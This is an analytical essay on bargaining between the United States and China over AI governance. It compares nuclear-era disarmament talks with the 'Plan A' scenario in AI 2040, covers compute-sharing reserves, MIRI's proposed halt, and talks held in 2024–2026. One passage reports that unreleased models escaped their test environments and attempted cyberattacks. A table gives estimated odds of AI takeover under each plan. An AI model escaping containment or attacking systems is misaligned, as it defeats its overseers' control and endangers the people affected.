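Access to data centres could cause a similar dispute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the strongest precedents for AI. However, those inspectors mostly visit states without nuclear weapons, so the test-ban talks are a closer guide to how two rivals might bargain over inspecting each other. An inspector counting chips in a data centre might also learn about unreleased models or military projects. The state that is behind in AI could fear that inspections would help its rival target export controls, while the state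 that is ahead could fear theft.

A formula might be easier to agree on than a fixed number. The parties could allow, say, one visit for every five unexplained readings from power meters or satellites, so that better remote monitoring would mean fewer visits. They could also copy the partial ban and limit only what they can see from outside. Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger showed that satellite images reveal large data centres. But such a limit would give both states more reason to spread their training across many small sites, the equivalent of testing underground.

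### Disarm first or inspect first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, offered the United Nations a plan under which it would give them up. According to a declassified American summary posted by ICAAD, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto its decisions. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, says an earlier American report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on immediate punishment for violators. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the making, possession and use of atomic weapons first, with controls to follow. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), his draft gave states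 three months to destroy their weapons.

Under Baruch's order of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, hand over its uranium and stop working on a bomb while the United States still had one. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would have cut its arsenal in stages, each after another set of controls was working. If the United States had stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would already have lost its secrecy and its best chance of catching up.

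The order of steps Gromyko proposed would have put the United States at risk. It would have had to destroy its atomic bombs, and with them its whole advantage, within three months, with no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. American scientists would still have known how to make more, but the government might not have found out in time that it needed them.

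Splitting the exchange into small steps, as Schelling recommended, would have been difficult. Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the American stockpile at about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946. Giving up one bomb at a time would have allowed only about six steps, and the last bomb could still have destroyed a city. The first few inspections might have revealed most of what Moscow wanted to hide.

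The Soviet Union later gave way on the order of steps, but the two sides still disagreed about how much power the inspectors should have. A 1949 paper in the National Library of New Zealand reports that the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky offered to bring in the ban and the controls at the same time. The Soviet Union proposed this again in January 1952 but, according to the ICAAD summary, insisted that the inspectors must not interfere in any country's domestic affairs. Goldschmidt calls the failure of the talks a "tragedy of mutual distrust" and attributes it to disagreement over both the stages and the controlling organisation.

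Both governments also had little reason to hurry. The American stockpile had grown to about two dozen bombs by mid-1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Each could expect a better fallback if it waited, even though the world was becoming more dangerous.

Soviet negotiators also objected to quotas. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive, a November 1948 directive told them that quotas for atomic production were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. A trailing state could object to a compute ratio on similar grounds, since fixing each side's share would not reduce the danger from the leader's larger share. It might accept a ratio only if the agreement also limited what the leader does with its chips.

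The timing of algorithm publication creates the same difficulty as the timing of disarmament. If the leader publishes before the trailing state opens its data centres, the leader might get no inspections in return. If the trailing state opens its data centres first, it reveals how many chips it has and where they are, and the leader might then decide not to publish. Neither side could take back its concession, because both concessions consist of information. In 1946, at least the United States could have reversed its concession by building new bombs.

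However, the parties can exchange information faster than they could hand over bombs. A neutral body could hold the leader's methods and the trailing state's chip records and release both on the same day. Setting up regular inspections would take longer, so the leader might release only some of its methods at first and the rest as the inspectors started work. The neutral body would also be an obvious target for spies.

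Secrets lose their bargaining value if they leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as the wartime bomb project's would not keep the key ideas of powerful AI from rival teams for long. A leader that expects its methods to leak within a year has a reason to trade them early. If it waits until inspections have removed every doubt about the other side, the methods may have already leaked and no longer be useful in a trade.

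## Proposals: the packages that have been drawn up for AI

Researchers have drawn up several agreements under which the United States and China would trade methods, inspections and a slower pace. The most detailed is Plan A, which six authors set out in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 work by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the two governments agree in 2029 to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors recommend the plan and do not predict that governments will adopt it, but they do predict what would follow if governments did. They chose a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible account of their success. The format also helps readers study a bargain, because the authors had to decide who concedes what, and when.

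### What Plan A would exchange

The main concessions and gains are as follows:

| | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead in models, the secrecy of its research, and access to its data centres | Access to China's data centres, a say over where Chinese chips go, and a slower race |
| China | Access to its data centres, a say over where its chips go, and its own chance of winning | American methods, access to American data centres, and protection from an American victory |
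| Other countries | Acceptance of the same rules | Published methods, data centres on their territory, and a share of the wealth |
| AI companies | Trade secrets, and control over how fast they train models | Permission to go on selling AI, with customers' use kept private |

Plan A would require every frontier company to open-source its algorithms, according to a summary on Substack, *Executive summary*. This is the largest American concession, but it may attract little attention. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected public discussion to shrink to five points, none of which mentions publishing research: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor compute, threaten to destroy each other's compute, and expect very fast change anyway.

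*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the steps in order. In 2029 the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their main purchases and sales. The two governments send inspectors to each other's sites and stop all new training runs, but existing models keep running. By the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most other countries have joined. Research restarts in 2030, and only then do the parties make almost all of it public.

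This order would partly settle the kind of dispute that Baruch and Gromyko had in 1946 over who goes first. The United States would publish nothing until it had a good count of China's chips, which suits it as the country in the lead. But China would also gain in the first year, because American laboratories would stop training and Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres. If either side abandoned Plan A after the first year, it would know a lot about the other's data centres but would not have the other's algorithms.

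China has reason to accept the plan because its alternative is poor. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the plan but is not a listed author, explains that Beijing shares Washington's worries about disruption and loss of control. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The tie would come from a ceiling on how capable any model may be, which both countries would raise together. Publishing algorithms alone would not produce a tie, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips. Under the ceiling, it could use its extra chips to run more copies of a model but not to train a better one.

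More copies could still matter a lot. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could crush its rival without ever having a better model. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. The parties would have to negotiate over factories and robots as well as laboratories, which would give them another ratio to dispute.

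### Dividing the chips

Once both sides have the same methods, the main difference between them is how many chips each has. Plan A would make this difference matter even more. Hamamoto reports that the parties would steer progress towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because inspectors can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked method. China would then want a larger share of the chips, and the United States would want assurance that it could regain its old advantage if the agreement ended.

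A stored reserve could meet both demands. Suppose that before the deal the United States has 80% of the world's compute, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%, so the compute ratio is 10. The agreement then lets the shares of working compute move to 35%, 20% and 45% by 2040, which brings the ratio down to 1.75. Alongside the working chips, the parties keep a second stock switched off under joint guard. They own this reserve in the original proportions and take back their shares if the deal ends. The ratio after a breakdown would depend on the size of the reserve:

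| Reserve, compared with working compute | US compute divided by China's | US share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 35% |
| Half as large | 3.1 | 50% |
| Equally large | 4.1 | 58% |
| Three times as large | 6.3 | 69% |

A moderate reserve would more than double the American advantage, though even a very large one would not restore the full ratio of 10. The parties would also have to keep adding new chips that nobody could use, because the world stock would keep growing. Hamamoto's figures imply a stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents near the start of Plan A, and put it at 60 billion in 2034. A reserve equal to the entire original stock would by then be less than half a per cent of working compute, and would leave the ratio at about 1.8. Idle chips also slow AI down, so some of the lost computing would be restraint that the parties wanted anyway.

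A reserve makes the United States more willing to sign, because it would lose less if the agreement failed. But it also makes the United States more willing to leave, because leaving would raise its advantage from 1.75 to 4.1. China would therefore want a smaller reserve, or a rule that a state which breaks the agreement forfeits its share. To apply that rule, someone would have to decide who broke the agreement.

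Plan A also includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction. As Hamamoto describes it, the two countries would build their new data centres where the rival's military could most easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own machines to prevent their capture. The same would happen to American machines in Mongolia. Both governments would know this in advance, which would give them a reason to stay in the deal.

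The losses might hurt one side more than the other, because the side with more factories can rebuild faster. Suppose the two states have 90 and 10 units of compute and can make 25 and 1 units a year, roughly the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. If nothing is destroyed, the first state has 10.5 times as much compute as the second a year after the collapse. If both lose nine-tenths of their compute, it has 17 times as much. Destruction on both sides would therefore favour the United States for as long as it had the better chip supply. China might reasonably ask for help with chip manufacturing before it agreed to put its data centres in Canada.

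### Whether Washington would agree

Plan A argues that China's participation condition could be met, but it assumes that the United States' would be. Alexander explains that the scenario makes the United States wise and far-sighted for the purposes of the story, while requiring its rivals to behave believably.

The authors do not expect that assumption to hold. They compared Plan A with four other courses the United States might take, and Hamamoto collects their estimates. The third column gives the median estimates of one author, Eli Lifland, for the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems that humans have failed to align with their own goals. The last column gives the range of odds across five of the authors:

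| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation, with measures such as export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading laboratory spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
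| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the alternatives in the table. If the American government believed those numbers, it would hardly need a concession. Under the formula from Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. An equal agreement, worth 1 if it succeeds, is worth 0.72 after allowing for a 28% chance of takeover. Even Plan C+ would be worth only 0.54, and that assumes the United States could slow down without reducing its chance of winning.

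A government that accepted that the agreement was 72% safe, but put the chance of disaster in a race below 40%, would prefer to race. If it thought the agreement was 90% safe, that threshold would fall to 25%. The odds of adoption therefore depend heavily on whether officials come to accept the paper's estimate of the danger. If they did not, better terms could only partly compensate.

Friedman (2026) argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington would find unacceptable, and vice versa. He also doubts that either state would keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power changed. He argues that inspection would not remove the need for trust, because each side would still rely on the other's initial declarations and on whoever interprets the evidence.

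The theory of package deals offers a partial answer to Friedman, since two governments can accept a whole package even if each would refuse parts of it. Friedman would be right if they cared only about relative gains. Otherwise, some exchanges could work. Mutual access to data centres is a plausible one, since each side gives up secrecy but learns about its rival.

But a legislature can reject a package because of a single clause, and *AI 2040* contains evidence against its own recommendation. In the branch of the story that leads to Plan C, China insists on checking American compliance for itself, the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors, and the talks fail. *AI 2040* evidently rates this outcome as more likely than the exchange of inspectors in Plan A. Friedman also notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the core verification work as not started or behind schedule,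 which would give opponents in Congress an easy reason for delay.

### Disputes after signing

Plan A covers chips in detail but has very little on how the parties would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that otherwise welcomes open research, calls the plan half of a deal for this reason. The parties would have to decide how fast to raise the ceiling, what evidence of safety is good enough, and which work counts as research that companies must publish. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left similar matters vague, and its members have argued about them for more than fifty years.

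Open research would help with some of these disputes. If everyone can see how each company trains its models, rival laboratories and outside auditors can point out dangers, and both governments will have the same evidence. That would make it harder for either government to exaggerate a risk in order to slow the other down. They might still disagree about how much risk is worth running, which published research can't settle. A government facing an economic crisis, for example, may want faster growth than its partner does.

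The most important procedural choice may be the default that applies when the United States and China cannot agree. Suppose the ceiling is at level 1, the United States wants to raise it to 3, and China prefers 2. If the ceiling stays at 1 without a joint decision, the United States will accept 2, which it prefers to 1. If the ceiling rises to 3 automatically unless both object, China has to offer something to slow the increase. The default acts as a new disagreement point inside the agreement, so negotiators would have good reason to fight over it before signing, perhaps as hard as over the compute ratio.

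A related worry is that China would be stronger if the agreement later fell apart. It would have the American methods, perhaps a larger share of the chips, and companies that had caught up with the frontier. The United States could take back any chips it had placed in a reserve, but not the secrets it had shared. Whether this should stop the United States from signing depends on how likely a collapse is and how much it would weaken the American position.

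Suppose winning is worth 1.5, a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the United States has an 80% chance of winning it now. Racing is then worth 0.84 to the United States, compared with 1 for an equal agreement that lasts. If the agreement's collapse would cut its chance of winning to 60%, racing afterwards would be worth only 0.63. The United States should therefore sign if it thinks the probability of collapse is below about 43%. If a reserve kept its chance of winning after a collapse at 75%, the United States could accept a probability of collapse of up to about 75%.

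Time spent on safety research has a similar effect. If the years under the agreement halved the risk of catastrophe to 15%, a later race would be worth 0.77 to the United States even with a 60% chance of winning, and the United States could accept a probability of collapse of up to 68%. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that fails early, after the United States has published its methods but before anyone has made much progress on safety. Publishing later, or publishing safety methods first, would reduce that exposure.

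China's improved fallback could also disrupt the agreement without ending it. In the same example, racing is worth 0.21 to China at the start and 0.42 after its chance of winning has doubled. The agreement is worth 1 to China, so it still has no reason to leave. But it has more power to demand new terms, and under the Nash rule a renegotiation would shift 0.21 from the United States to China. If a plan has no procedure for changing the terms, they would have to be renegotiated in a crisis.

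Alexander doubts that any such agreement could last long. He cites the American–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades before they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says lasted barely two years. Monitoring would also become harder as technology improved. He concludes that the parties should aim to get what they want within a decade or two. That gives Plan A a rough end date. As 2040 approached, the two governments would be bargaining over the arrival of superintelligence, with far more at stake than in any earlier round.

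### A halt lasting decades

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would postpone superintelligence until someone knew how to build it safely, potentially for decades. The researchers drafted treaty text and a set of stages leading up to the full agreement. They acknowledge that it would sacrifice the American lead and useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think it is worthwhile because they expect racing to build superintelligence to be even more dangerous.

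Roussel and colleagues found that a mutual pause preserves the United States' lead, but the country would lose its lead in a long halt. After a year, American laboratories would still have better methods and many more chips. After twenty years, Chinese factories might have caught up, and engineers everywhere would know what the leaders once kept secret. A short pause is therefore likely to require a payment from the leader to the trailing state, whereas a long halt may require one in the other direction.

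The previous example illustrates the size of that payment. Racing now is worth 0.84 to the United States and 0.21 to China. Suppose a long halt reduces the risk of catastrophe to 5% but leaves the two countries with equal chances of winning afterwards. Racing after the halt is then worth about 0.71 to each. China gains 0.50 and the United States loses 0.13, so China could pay the United States enough to make the halt acceptable to both. If the present risk of catastrophe were above about 41%, the United States would accept without any payment. These figures leave out the losses from waiting, which would be considerable over several decades.

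Payments could be harder to fund under a halt than under Plan A. A slowdown that still produces useful AI also produces wealth to share, and *AI 2040* projects that real output will grow by about 50% in 2032 alone. It describes that number as uncertain, but even a tenth of that growth would pay for substantial transfers. Under a halt, governments would have to finance payments from ordinary growth, or offer trade access and other concessions that have little to do with AI.

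A halt would be simpler to negotiate in that the parties would not have to agree how quickly to raise a ceiling, and the companies could keep their methods secret as far as inspection allowed. But it would be hard to sustain politically, because each new government would inherit the costs and see few benefits, since the disaster the halt was preventing would not have happened.

Comparing the two proposals is not entirely fair to Plan A, because a more detailed plan exposes more of its weaknesses. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, points out that no competing plan has a public scenario nearly as detailed. A similar year-by-year account of a halt might reveal problems that the treaty text does not.

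### Offers that leave the United States ahead

Some proposals start from what Washington would find easier to accept. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes allowing exports while keeping a fixed American advantage in compute. The United States would tie the quality of the chips it sells to the quality of those China can make. The article adds that quantity matters as much as quality, because developers could build competitive models with enough older chips.

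To hold the ratio at 9, for example, the United States could let China's total compute grow by 10 units whenever its own grew by 90. American companies could sell China 6 of those 10 units if Chinese factories made 4, but only 3 if the factories made 7. China would get more chips in the short run, but building more factories would not increase its total compute until they could together make more than 10 units. This arrangement is attractive to the United States, but Beijing may see it as a trap.

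This policy requires no agreement and no restraint from China. It would meet the participation conditions of American chipmakers and probably of Chinese AI companies, which want the chips. But it would use up a valuable bargaining asset. If China can already buy chips up to the ratio, the United States can't later offer those chips in return for inspections or a slower pace. It would have to threaten to stop the sales instead, and threatening to withdraw something tends to cause more resentment than offering to provide it.

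In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that threats would be necessary. They argue that China will not sign an agreement on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to throttle China's progress and to stop throttling it in exchange for a slowdown on both sides. In bargaining terms, the threat worsens China's outcome without a deal, and lifting the threat serves as the payment.

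The first point is a serious problem for any deal that only freezes the compute ratio. China might accept a ratio of 9 for three years but not permanently. The second point is less certain, because China could respond to throttling by spending more on its own chip industry. Like existing chip controls, the threat of throttling gives China a reason to sign only if signing brings relief.

Anthropic, whose policy paper had argued for protecting the American lead, has since called for a slower pace. According to Goldstein and Salib, its head and those of OpenAI and xAI all did so in September 2026, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The two positions are consistent, since a slowdown is safer for a leader with a comfortable margin. China would be less willing to slow down on terms that protected the American lead.

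### What other countries would get

Plan A treats most other countries as followers, something like observers with little real vote. Alexander expects them to accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI, and a share of the wealth. He does not think their consent is strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI, and he describes the main chipmaking countries outside those two as closely controlled client states.

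That underestimates the countries that supply the chips. A plan to control all new chips needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, and of South Korea, which Hamamoto lists among the few places that make AI chips. All three depend on the United States for security and might well comply, but they could also ask for more than observer status. Canada and Mongolia would have even more reason to bargain, because they would host the data centres that the great powers might attack.

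Other countries also have an alternative, though its value is disputed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", middle-sized states with AI ambitions, could build frontier models together. It puts the American share of world compute at about 75%. If China has another 10%, all other countries combined have about 15%. That might be enough for a joint project to stay near the frontier, especially if others publish their methods, but it would not be enough to win a race against the United States.

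The value of this alternative depends on the agreement. Plan A would make the partnership's task easier, because the partnership would receive every published method and a ceiling would stop the leaders from pulling away. MIRI's proposal would stop such a project before it reached the frontier, so to accept it, the partnership's members would need to value the added safety more than their lost independence. In the Plan C branch of *AI 2040*, Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that prevents a sudden acceleration and still lets countries like them run their own frontier projects. A package that offered them only access to American models would fall short of those demands.

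Money could make up part of the difference. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan A, American adults receive a yearly dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Even $1,200 a year would be a large addition to many people's incomes, and the payments would grow more than sevenfold. But the ratio of American to foreign payments would rise from about 38 to 1 to about 110 to 1. Plan A describes this as unfair but a concession to political reality.

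A government might accept the payment if it compared it only with what it would get without a deal, but it might refuse if it cared about relative gains, particularly if it expected the wealth to become military power. The deal also has a commitment problem, because by 2035 the United States would have little to fear from withholding a poor country's share. A data centre inside the recipient's borders is better security than a promise of future income, if the recipient can keep control of it. A formal vote on the agreement's rules would also help the recipient resist later cuts.

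Plan B offers benefits on harsher terms. The president invites other countries to join an American-led coalition and share its AI, and treats those that refuse as adversaries. This threat gives countries a stronger reason to join, so Washington could offer less for each country's consent. However, other countries would have no satisfactory way to check that the United States itself was complying. China would be outside the coalition, and the authors expect escalating sabotage, with a high risk of war.

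### What companies would get

Companies would not be parties to any of these agreements, but they could obstruct them. Plan A would take away their most valuable secrets and let dozens of competitors catch up. A laboratory whose market share fell from 30% to 3% would need the market to grow tenfold to keep the same revenue. The economic growth in the scenario might be enough for that. Profits would probably grow more slowly than revenue, because customers could choose between many similar models and governments would charge fees for permits to run compute and robots.

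Laboratories could more easily bear a rule requiring them to publish each method a year after inventing it, because they could earn something from their lead in the meantime. But the delay would give the trailing state less and keep outside researchers from checking the newest and most dangerous models. Governments could instead buy the methods. The price would be very high, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies here too, because each company knows much better than the government what its secrets are worth.

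Companies in the trailing state would gain more, since they would receive American methods and give up few advantages. Chipmakers might do well under Plan A, in which compute keeps growing, and badly under a long halt. Investors in data centres would have the most to fear from a sudden stop. In the scenario, the data centres under construction in 2028 cost twice the American military budget. The 2029 pause lets existing models keep serving customers, which would protect part of that investment.

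Companies may not remain independent long enough to receive any of this. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership of the laboratories. On this argument, leaders would have no reason to negotiate with China unless they believed that superintelligence was as dangerous as the plan supposes, and in that case they would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. This overstates the conflict, because governments regulate other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, without always owning them. Nationalisation would still simplify the bargain, because the American government could publish methods it owned without first having to win over, compensate or compel the companies that invented them.

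## Observation: what the United States and China have offered each other

The United States and China have held official talks about AI since 2024, but neither government has publicly offered the other an exchange like the one in Plan A. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Over the same period they have bargained hard over chips and rare earths, but almost always as trade issues.

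| | On offer | Asked for | Refused or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Both: talks on the risks of AI | China: relief from American restrictions | US: any negotiation over them |
| Chip licences, August and December 2025 | US: permission for Chinese companies to buy certain chips | US: a share of the revenue | China: most of the purchases |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Both: an official dialogue on AI. China: aircraft and farm purchases, and help with rare earths | US: steps to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Any signed text on AI |
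| Washington, September 2026 | Both: an AI incident channel and tariff cuts | China: looser chip controls. US: more rare earths | Chip controls |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both: human involvement in military decisions that use AI | China: coordination on AI risks. US: larger farm purchases | Chip controls |

### Geneva

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in California. According to the White House (2024), the American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. But the controls were not on offer. The South China Morning Post (2024) quoted an American official as saying that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation".

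Beijing objected to the controls anyway. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes China's official account of the talks, which says China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. PBS reports that the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and that China also recognised in its statement that AI poses risks.

Public statements do not support the stronger claim, made in some accounts, that Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. Later in 2024, with the controls still in force, the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. China therefore cannot have made lifting the controls a strict condition for every agreement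 on safety, though the controls may have made it less willing to talk. The two sides held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years.

### Licences that Beijing did not want

In August 2025, the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Nvidia's chip was the H20, a weakened model designed to comply with US export controls. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

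According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. By July 2026 an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

On paper this was a large concession. Ten full quotas would have totaled 750,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The purchases would therefore have added more than a third to its stock. A compute ratio of 9 would have fallen to about 6.5 if nothing else had changed.

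The most likely reason for Beijing's refusal is industrial policy. An H200 sold in China can mean a lost sale for Huawei or another local chipmaker, and Washington could revoke the licences once Chinese developers depended on the chips. Suppose the chips are worth 3 to China's AI companies, but its chipmakers lose 2 in sales and the state loses another 2 from the new dependence. The AI companies want to buy, but a government that considers all three effects counts a net loss of 1, so it stops the shipments.

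A side payment has to make a deal more valuable to the reluctant party, and a licence that Beijing doesn't want cannot do that. In the earlier example of a package deal, restraint and a fixed compute ratio together gave the leader +2 and the trailing state −1. If the leader adds licences that nobody uses, those payoffs stay the same and the trailing state still refuses. This is true even if the leader values its chips highly or found the sale politically difficult to approve.

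Beijing's refusal could also be a bargaining tactic, since accepting H200s might weaken its case for something better. Looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), while Chinese customs was turning licensed chips away. That combination would make sense if Beijing mainly wanted chip-making equipment, newer chips, or some assurance that Washington would not cut it off again. Granting any of these might be a real side payment, though the United States would also be giving up more.

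The American government's share of the revenue is not a payment for restraint either. At $30,000 a chip, 750,000 H200s would sell for $22.5 billion, of which about $5.6 billion would go to the US Treasury. That money might compensate the American government for a smaller lead in compute, but China would receive none of it and would promise nothing about how it used the chips. The arrangement could make restraint harder to negotiate later, because the American government would have a financial reason not to threaten to stop the exports.

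The fee also makes the chips a less generous offer. Suppose Nvidia could sell an H200 elsewhere for $27,000 and a Chinese company would pay up to $33,000. Without a fee, any price in between would suit both. With a 25% fee, Nvidia would have to charge at least $36,000 to keep $27,000, which is more than the Chinese company would pay.

The two governments have traded technology controls directly, but not in exchange for restraint. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed in November 2025 to effectively end its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In return, the United States cut some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. This looks more like a successful package deal than the chip licences do, because each government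 wanted what the other was giving up. However, both had imposed the main restrictions earlier that year, so the deal largely removed recent threats.

### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Accounts differ on whether Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing produced an agreement, partly because some describe trade and others AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists many trade commitments. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths. The two governments would also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The list also covers poultry and beef, but it does not include AI or chips.

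The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that nothing was signed on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirming, four days after Trump's visit ended, that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. The official record therefore supports only an agreement to talk about AI.

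The two sides had not settled what to talk about. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a protocol of best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026). The Chinese announcement included no agenda, but before the summit China's ambassador in Washington had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. Non-state actors are an easy place to start because neither government gives up anything it values by keeping AI from terrorists, so neither needs compensation.

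Trump told reporters that Nvidia's H200 had come up in Beijing, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). But Stan reports that the US trade representative said chip export controls were not discussed. Both could be right, because Washington had already licensed the H200 and the leaders could have talked about the stalled deliveries without talking about relaxing the controls. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Neither side presented chips as part of a bargain over AI.

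### Washington: an alert channel beside tariffs and rare earths

Bessent had expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took more than four months to start. The first session came in the week of Xi's visit to Washington in September, after Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the regular economic and trade consultations. The governments were therefore discussing AI, tariffs and investment in the same round of talks, which would make it easier to combine the three in a package deal.

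The summit ended with agreements on several of these subjects. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments would create a channel for handling AI incidents, hold another AI dialogue in November and continue work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. They also extended their trade truce by two months, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tons of American coal. The United States was still pressing China to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", ten months after China had agreed to drop its controls. This dispute remained unresolved even though rare earths are much easier to count than promises about AI research.

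Nothing in the public statements suggests that the tariff cuts and the AI channel were traded for each other. The channel probably required no concession in return, because both countries benefit from hearing about a dangerous accident early. It also requires much less than restraint would, since each government has to warn the other about an accident but can keep building the kind of system that caused it. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those details matter because a warning also gives a rival information about what the sender's models can do.

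The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese version called it an AI dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference is harmless for a hotline but would cause problems in an agreement limiting superintelligence in the usual sense of the word.

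On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Two days before the summit, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Bessent was proposing the incident channel to China. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public statements and private diplomacy do not fully match.

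### Shenzhen and the rule on remote access

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US government expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release comes closer to restraint than a hotline does, but exchanging practices would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

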